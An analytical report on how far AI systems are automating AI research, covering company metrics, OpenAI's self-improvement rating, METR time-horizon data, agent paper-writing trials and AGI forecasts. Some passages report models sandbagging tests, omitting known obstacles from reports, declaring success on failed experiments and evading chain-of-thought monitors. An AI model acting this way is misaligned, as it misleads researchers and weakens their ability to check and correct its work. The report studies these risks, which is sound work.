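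Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence in an essay summarised in the Russian article *Что будет после AGI* ("What will happen after AGI"). He defines superintelligence as AI that consistently outperforms large groups of specialists on work that takes people years. One route is recursive self-improvement, and the others are larger models with more data and computing, new technical approaches, and large numbers of cooperating agents.

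Genewein doesn't assume that self-improvement would keep accelerating. Each improvement may take more effort than the last, and a system that misjudges its own results could stall or get worse. But he thinks AI could go far beyond human level because computing keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep getting more efficient. According to the essay, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and training algorithms have become 3 to 6 times as efficient each year. If that continued for a decade, work that now costs $1 billion in computing might cost only $1,000.

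Such a trend might not last a decade, and a thousand-dollar version of today's AI would still have today's weaknesses. It would help most with problems where a checker can pick out a good answer from a million attempts. Choosing a research question isn't that kind of problem, so AI research could speed up a lot before AI got any better at choosing its own problems.

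## How much AI research AI does today

AI research can speed itself up only if AI does a large part of it, and several companies say their AI now does. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own figures because they can't observe the work inside the laboratories. Each company chose what to measure, measured it and decided what to publish. Some figures count code and others count tasks, and neither directly shows whether research is going faster.

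### What the companies report

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, meaning code that engineers accepted into its software. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The figure doesn't separate hard code from easy code. An engineer might write the 50 lines that define a new training method and leave Claude to write 500 lines of tests, charts and file handling. Claude would then have written 91% of the code, even though the engineer wrote the part that contains the idea. The share can also rise without saving anyone any work. If an engineer keeps writing 1,000 lines a week and Claude adds 4,000 that nobody would have bothered to write before, Claude's share is 80%.

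In September Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself. It estimated that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development work on Anthropic's models, up from under 1% in February. According to ABC News, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise.

"Leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role, because a person decides what the project is for, which is normally the leader's job. Claude does most of the rest. For example, a researcher might ask why a new mixture of training data makes a model worse at algebra, and Claude might then run the comparisons, find the cause and write up the answer. That is much more than writing code on request, and going from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% could be too high if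 Claude rates its own contribution too generously.

Anthropic hasn't said how close it is to having models improve themselves without people, but it has encouraged its competitors to publish similar figures. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told ABC News that the company's charts show research getting steadily closer to full autonomy. He thinks this is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

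In October 2025, Altman set OpenAI a deadline of September 2026 for an AI research intern and March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first deadline. According to ABC News, the intern is a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities.

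Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took 4 to 8 hours. This figure leaves out the tasks that failed. For example, if 80 out of 100 such tasks succeeded and 45 of those needed help, the agent would have finished only 35 of the 100 by itself.

An automated researcher would presumably need much less direction than the intern, although it could do entire projects alone and still rely on people to choose the questions. OpenAI also says it isn't committed to the fastest possible route. In the same announcement, it said that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision should depend on whether people can stay in control and on informed democratic choices. Elon Musk sounded more enthusiastic in March, when he said of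 xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", but he gave no figure.

### What OpenAI means by "High"

On 17 November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. A model can meet the definition of "High" without having begun to improve itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for handling dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if it is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, is for fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by a research agent better than any human scientist, or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. If OpenAI still used this wording in November, it was claiming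 that Astra is a very good assistant.

The rating is still a change from July, when none of the models OpenAI released reached High for AI self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High but its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol didn't, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI calls Astra the first High model it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

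Five tests inform the rating, according to the system card passages that thezvi quotes. OpenAI treats the first two as an initial stage and the other three as a secondary stage.

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Read the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Identifying the cause of the failure |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program, called a kernel, for an OpenAI chip | The same output as an existing kernel, but faster |
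| NanoGPT | Change how a small language model learns | Less training time to reach a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Give an already-trained model further training | A better result on a chosen task, within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition | A good rank against reference solutions |

These are real parts of the job. Engineers at AI companies spend a lot of time finding out why experiments failed, and a faster kernel saves money every time it runs. But in every test, the answer can be checked. Somebody already knows why the experiment failed, and timing the kernels shows which is faster. None of the tests measures whether a model can judge if an experiment is worth running, so a model could do very well on all five and still not know what to try next.

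thezvi calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly models go from "not that helpful" to "very helpful" once they are good enough. The models in METR's speedrun trial did much less well, but they started from a version that people had already heavily optimised. How impressive a jump is depends heavily on how much easy improvement the starting version leaves.

Other results make the two models look closer. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6.2 Sol is only slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra, though only one of them is rated High. thezvi doesn't think the tests are very informative on their own, but considers them good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the models internally. Outsiders can't check that experience, though it may well be the better evidence, since the definition is about how much the model helps researchers.

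Test scores can also mislead because a model that recognises a test might try harder than usual or hold back. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi suspects that Astra held back on some of the biology tests, where OpenAI's own scores barely changed but one outside evaluator found large improvements. If it also held back on the research tests, the scores would understate what it can do.

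### Why writing most of the code need not double the pace

Suppose a researcher spends three weeks of a ten-week project writing code, four waiting for experiments to run, and three choosing what to test and interpreting the results. Now suppose AI writes 80% of the code and, for simplicity, does so instantly and without mistakes. This saves 2.4 weeks, so the project takes 7.6 weeks instead of ten, and research goes about 1.3 times as fast.

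If writing code takes three weeks of a ten-week project, having AI write all the code would cut the project to seven weeks and raise the pace to 1.4 times the old one. If AI wrote 80% of the code, the project would take 7.6 weeks. Someone also has to read what the AI wrote, and if that takes half a week, the total rises to 8.1 weeks. For an 80% share to double the pace, writing code would have to take up more than six of the ten weeks.

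The same example shows how engineers at Anthropic could honestly report that Claude makes them four times as productive while the company's models improve much less than four times as fast as before. Suppose the fourfold gain applies to everything except the four weeks of waiting. The other six weeks shrink to one and a half, so the project takes five and a half weeks instead of ten, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

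The best reason to think the example is too pessimistic is that a researcher can start a second project during those four weeks, and with a good assistant perhaps a fifth and a sixth. But each project needs chips for its experiments, so at some point the laboratory has more projects than it can run.

In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI was suggesting over 30% of the company's code, and that Google estimated this had increased engineering speed by about 10%. Both numbers are far out of date, and the gap between them may have narrowed, because agents that complete whole tasks save more time than tools that complete single lines. Pichai called speed the more important measure, but few companies have published it.

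People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks on software they knew well, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Today's agents are so much better that the 19% figure no longer applies. The gap between belief and measurement still matters, because surveys such as Anthropic's rely on such beliefs. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the new result unreliable. Their reluctance probably means the tools had become useful, but it also makes such trials harder to run.

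### Whether research has sped up

Anthropic has looked at whether AI is speeding up AI progress, and said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up. This finding is more useful than the 80% or 26% figures because it concerns the result of the work, and because an AI company has little to gain from publishing it.

It also fits the 26%. If Claude took over 26 of every 100 days of work that people used to do, and needed no supervision, people would have 74 days of work left and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision would make the gain smaller, while Claude's help with much of the work it doesn't lead would make it larger. These numbers don't rule out a doubling, but it isn't surprising that one hasn't happened yet.

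It is hard to tell from public data how much AI is speeding up AI research. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily since late 2024. This could mean that AI isn't speeding up progress, but if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be helping to keep progress from slowing. Companies have also been adding chips and staff the whole time. Measuring AI's contribution would require a comparison with a laboratory that doesn't use AI, and none exists.

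A steepening trend can also be misleading. Anthropic's trend on the index has become steeper, but thezvi points out that the company used to trail OpenAI. The change may partly reflect Anthropic catching up with more money and a new focus, since it is easier to reach a level that a rival has already reached. For OpenAI's version of the index, he finds too few data points to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is above the trend or on it.

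In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam reviewed the evidence. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though models improved a lot that year at nearly everything else. His review doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the High rating, which OpenAI released two months later.

The best-documented case of a single finished improvement is still one from 2025, when Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one of the kernels in Gemini's training 23% faster, cutting Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time, because a program that runs 23% faster needs 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%.

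A 1% saving is a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is a small contribution to progress. Around 178 successive savings of 1% would match the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Epoch AI estimates, so AlphaEvolve's improvement equalled about two days of the field's normal progress. The system also saved engineers' time. Google said that work of this kind had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments. Today's agents may be finding many such savings every week. If so, the companies know how many, and a count of them with the size of each would be a better measure of self-improvement than the share of code that AI writes.

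### Four attempts at a whole paper

The companies' figures are for AI working alongside some of the best researchers in the field. Independent trials in which an agent works alone on an open-ended question are better evidence of what AI can do without those researchers.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Trehan and Chopra, of Lossfunk, a small AI laboratory in India, wanted to give the models as little structure as possible. Six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came up with ideas, turned them into testable hypotheses, planned experiments, judged the results, revised the plans and outlined the paper. Claude Code wrote and ran the programs and wrote the paper's text.

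The agents got their ideas by combining pairs of published papers. The researchers started with more than 135 papers and narrowed the ideas down to four, using AI reviewers to help make the shortlist. They also asked the original papers' authors whether the ideas were good and feasible before settling on the four, so people were already doing a good part of the choosing.

| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
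|---|---|---|
| Get AI players to cooperate with partners they have never practised with | Failed while running the experiments | Drifted from the plan; fell back on habits from training |
| Plan ahead inside a world model of an unpredictable environment | Failed when the results were evaluated | Drifted from the plan; poor scientific taste |
| Train a world model to predict how images look, not each pixel | Failed when the results were evaluated | Drifted from the plan; fell back on habits from training |
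| Detect attempts to trick a chatbot by checking how much its answers vary | Accepted at a conference | Fell back on habits from training; lost track of earlier work |

In all three failures, the agent drifted from the experiment it was supposed to run. The second attempt was meant to combine two published methods, but the agent ran into time limits with only 1% of the training done. It mistook the slowness for an error and switched to a simpler, standard method, which it described as more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research. The new program could run, but it no longer tested the idea. In the third attempt, a mistake in rebuilding an existing system for comparison led the agent to simplify the experiment repeatedly instead of finding the mistake.

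The agent's habits from training led to more mundane mistakes. When told to search for the latest version of a piece of software, it skipped the search and installed an old version it remembered. It relied on memory like this even when the instructions were explicit, and after an error it tended to blame the newer software and go back to the old one. Trehan and Chopra connect this to an observation by the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who noticed while working with GPT-5 Pro that models are "overly confident in the power of existing methods". Papers seldom explain why the obvious approach doesn't work, so models have little text to learn this from.

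The fourth attempt produced *The Consistency Confound*, which reports that a method for catching manipulative prompts can fail as chatbots become better behaved. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one. One of its three AI reviewers was enthusiastic, while the other two and a human expert gave borderline verdicts. The human reviewer found the paper technically sound but saw its originality mainly in showing the limits of a method borrowed from elsewhere.

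Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had a similar success in 2025. With the organisers' consent, it submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference. This paper, too, was about a plausible idea that hadn't worked. Negative results are useful and researchers publish too few of them, but a system that can only show that something doesn't work hasn't invented anything.

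Trehan and Chopra give two accounts of how much people contributed to writing the Lossfunk paper. On the conference's form, they rated the writing as at least 95% AI, with people doing a final check and minor editing. Elsewhere they say that people and Claude Code went through the text together twice, the second time to tone down claims that were too optimistic, and that the paper needed this for its quality. Both accounts can be true, since toning down a claim may take only a few words, but those words could easily decide whether the paper is right. People also ended most of the failed experiments, although one of the six agents was meant to decide what to do after a failure.

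### The same test with newer models

Those attempts used models from 2025, and that kind of drift may be much rarer now. Some agents can build an operating system in eight days, so they evidently don't give up whenever a program runs slowly.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more recent trial in July 2026, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was about the same.

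Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had spent months on their own answers, though they also knew the questions best. Taken with the Lossfunk attempts, the result suggests that the difficulty has shifted from carrying out experiments to producing good research. In 2025 the agents often couldn't carry out the experiment they had planned. By mid-2026 they could, but two sets of experts didn't think the resulting research was good. People also supplied the questions in this trial, and none of the companies claims to have automated that step.

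GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than this trial. Repeating it with them would be cheap compared with almost all other AI research. If either model passed, that would be much stronger evidence that an automated researcher is coming than another rise in the share of code written by AI.

### Who checks the work

Lossfunk's list of failures also includes overexcitement, where the agents declared success when an experiment had obviously failed. A person who reads every result will catch this, but someone who supervises hundreds of agents can't read everything and has to rely on what the agents report.

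Newer models haven't solved this problem, and by one measure it has got worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports, in its section on "blocker deception", that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Suppose an agent delivers 50 results a week, two of them rest on a problem it didn't mention, and nobody knows which two. Checking all 50 at half a day each would take 25 working days, which is most of the time the agent saved, but without those checks the next experiments would build on two false results.

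OpenAI warns, in passages quoted by thezvi, that a model doing AI research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Any of this might look like ordinary work and do no harm until a later model depended on it. In some tests, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, though monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

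An obvious solution is to have other models do the checking, and OpenAI has started to do this. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model whose training was supervised in significant part by other models. Models can check research fast enough to keep up with the agents producing it. This works well when the checker can rerun the code and compare the numbers. But deciding whether an experiment tested the right thing takes the same kind of judgment that the agents in these trials lacked, so the checking model may well miss the same mistakes.

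## How long systems work without help, and what forecasters expect

An agent that overlooks its own mistakes has more chances to make a serious one the longer it works. Yann LeCun has argued for years that this limits any system that builds its answers one piece at a time. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

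The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If it notices and repairs 95% of its errors, only one step in 2,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and it completes 1,000 steps without one 61% of the time. Agents do repair errors, especially in programming, where a crash or a failed test shows that something has gone wrong, but a badly chosen experiment may run without any such sign.

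Some evidence from early 2025 supported LeCun. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Models at the time completed almost every task that took a person less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

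In the paper of the same name, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

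success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

A horizon measures task length by how long a person would need, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would, so Fable 5.2's eight days of work on an operating system don't correspond to any particular horizon. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task either, because they could be divided among many people. METR's professionals start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new employee would, and someone who already knew it might need far less time.

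| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

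The first four values come from the table METR (2026) published in January, when it added longer tasks and removed faulty ones. In March it corrected a calculation error, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks affects the values even more. On the older set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes.

In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is 3.6-fold growth a year, but every 89 days since 2024, which is 17-fold growth a year. The newest estimate falls between these rates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that METR now finds a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The last row of the table comes from the same second-hand account.

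Assuming a 40-hour work week, the length of project that models can complete half the time must double 5.6 times to reach one that takes a person a year. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen by about May 2028, or by the autumn of 2029 at the slower rate since 2019.

But METR's measurements have become much less precise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had very few long tasks and had to guess how long a person would need for many of them. When a model solves nearly every task, there is also little data on the task length at which its success rate falls to half. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

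On 20 November 2026, the day of the Riemann announcement, METR released a new version with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure".

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord turned LeCun's argument into a testable model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

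success = 0.5^(t/h)

The length at which success reaches 80% is h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes. The model also overestimates GPT-5's 80% horizon, though by less. It predicts 44 minutes, and METR measured 25, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

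These agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and probably more reliable on long ones. If METR's curve passes through both of Opus 4.5's values, s is about 0.58, and the curve gives a 28% chance of success on a task that takes a person 24 hours. Ord's model gives 3% for the same task.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent had a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 50 hours on the other half, its overall 50% horizon would be about 250 minutes and its 80% horizon about 43 minutes. The ratio would be 0.17, close to GPT-5's 0.18, even though Ord's rule would hold exactly for each kind of task.

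How quickly success falls as tasks get longer makes a huge difference to unsupervised invention, which usually takes months. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete a project needing 1,000 hours of human work about once in 34 million attempts. If its success curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's, it would succeed 13% of the time. Nobody has tested agents on enough tasks of that length to know which estimate is closer.

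A 13% success rate would be excellent where a checker can pick out the good attempt, but repeated attempts help only if the failures are partly due to chance. On a task like those GPT-5 always failed, a hundred more attempts would probably fail too, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a given invention is such a task. Without a checker, someone also has to read all the failed attempts. Opus 4.5 failed one in five 27-minute tasks, so a person would have to check even its short steps to be safe.

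### Work without an answer key

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people on social media sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers. METR warns against this reading because its usual tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Invention rarely involves tasks that are self-contained or that a program can score.

The November update included some tasks that needed judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test takes some invention, because the designer has to work out what is worth measuring and how to measure it.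 The test-design result is more relevant to this report's question than the work-week figure, although it covers only one kind of design and rests on the opinion of one organisation's staff.

Figures from companies' own projects are also lower than those in METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon at OpenAI was thus roughly three hours, far less than a work week. But doubling the length of the task lowered success only from 46% to 35%, whereas a constant hourly failure rate would have lowered it to about 21%. The kind of work mattered more than its length, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training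 runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart to the newest models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR's comparison uses newcomers to the code, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

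In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Central forecast |
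|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
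| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents can do the work of an employee | about 2035 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation completely | 2116 |

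Only the definition in the top row clearly requires AI to invent. A company that did without its human researchers would need its AI to choose experiments and judge the results, at least within AI research. A system could meet Metaculus's easier definition without producing any new ideas.

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording matters. It asked 2,778 researchers about tasks and about occupations, and their answers were 69 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. Either the respondents imagined very different things when answering the two questions, or they hadn't thought hard about both. I would be surprised if people answering the other surveys were much more consistent.

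The Forecasting Research Institute's date is also conditional. Its experts' median was 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI arriving by 2050 was roughly 40%. The institute's superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, gave 2047 under the same condition.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question does not specify which approaches count as current, although the result is often quoted as a verdict on language models. Reasoning models were new at the time, and a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting reinforcement learning and tools to supply what scaling could not.

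### What changed in November

The shortest forecasts got shorter on 10 November, ten days before the Riemann proof, so the proof wasn't the reason. On 5 November, METR had published a study of Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, though METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of METR's study.

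The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates mainly because of the study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the superhuman AI researcher in the table's first row to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

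These are large changes for three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast an easier milestone, the "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070. By November he expected the harder milestone in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to November 2027 during the year.

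One of the group's methods shows why such dates move easily. It starts with an estimate of how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In August Kokotajlo put this speed-up at 2, which is a gain of 1 (the speed-up minus 1). He assumed that the gain doubles every 5 months and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a speed-up of 4 and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. With those numbers, the same calculation from August gives June 2027.

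The November forecast also seems hard to reconcile with METR's tests of judgment. When the AI Futures Project fits its full model to the reported acceleration, AI matches a median researcher in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, by September 2026 in the central case. A median researcher would presumably produce at least one useful test for METR. Designing tests is a different skill from choosing experiments, and Anthropic may have better models in-house, but a forecast that relies so heavily on taste should account for this result.

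Others who expect rapid progress are more cautious. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. By contrast, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or overthrow a government. Mother Jones notes that most people in AI safety still expect such dangers in a few years, not a few months.

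No large panel has published a general AGI forecast since the Riemann proof. The proof should make forecasters less confident about what AI can't do in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about the model car.

### How past predictions turned out

Sceptics have a poor record of predicting specific things that language models would never do. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said a model trained only on text would therefore never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". ChatGPT, released that November, could say that the object would move, though his wider doubts about what such models can learn about the physical world may still be right.

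Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Its forecast of what AI would be able to do was wrong. He was closer to the truth about pretraining, which later gave smaller gains on its own, and about chatbots' tendency to make things up. "A wall" has no date or measure, so his supporters and opponents can both claim to be right.

Experts' numerical forecasts have often been too low, especially in mathematics. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July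 2025.

Coding scores, by contrast, fell short of forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) cite a survey whose respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best score was 81%, perhaps partly because faulty tests rejected correct solutions.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, took the trend seriously, but her forecast was still too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought that was much too low, and GPT-6 Astra's reported work week is at the very top of her January range.

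*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a predicted year of progress took about 18 months. They later raised their estimate to 75%, and in August 2026 they put it between 70% and 90%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the scenario's prediction, while its coding scores fell short.

The time horizon is harder to grade because the group's original chart contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the chart. That curve reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, and a commenter on tdo's LessWrong thread couldn't see how any model would reach 4 hours by December. No model did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours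 a few months later, in early 2026.

Predictions of full human-level AI have been the least accurate. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. At that point, the best model METR had measured succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take people five hours.
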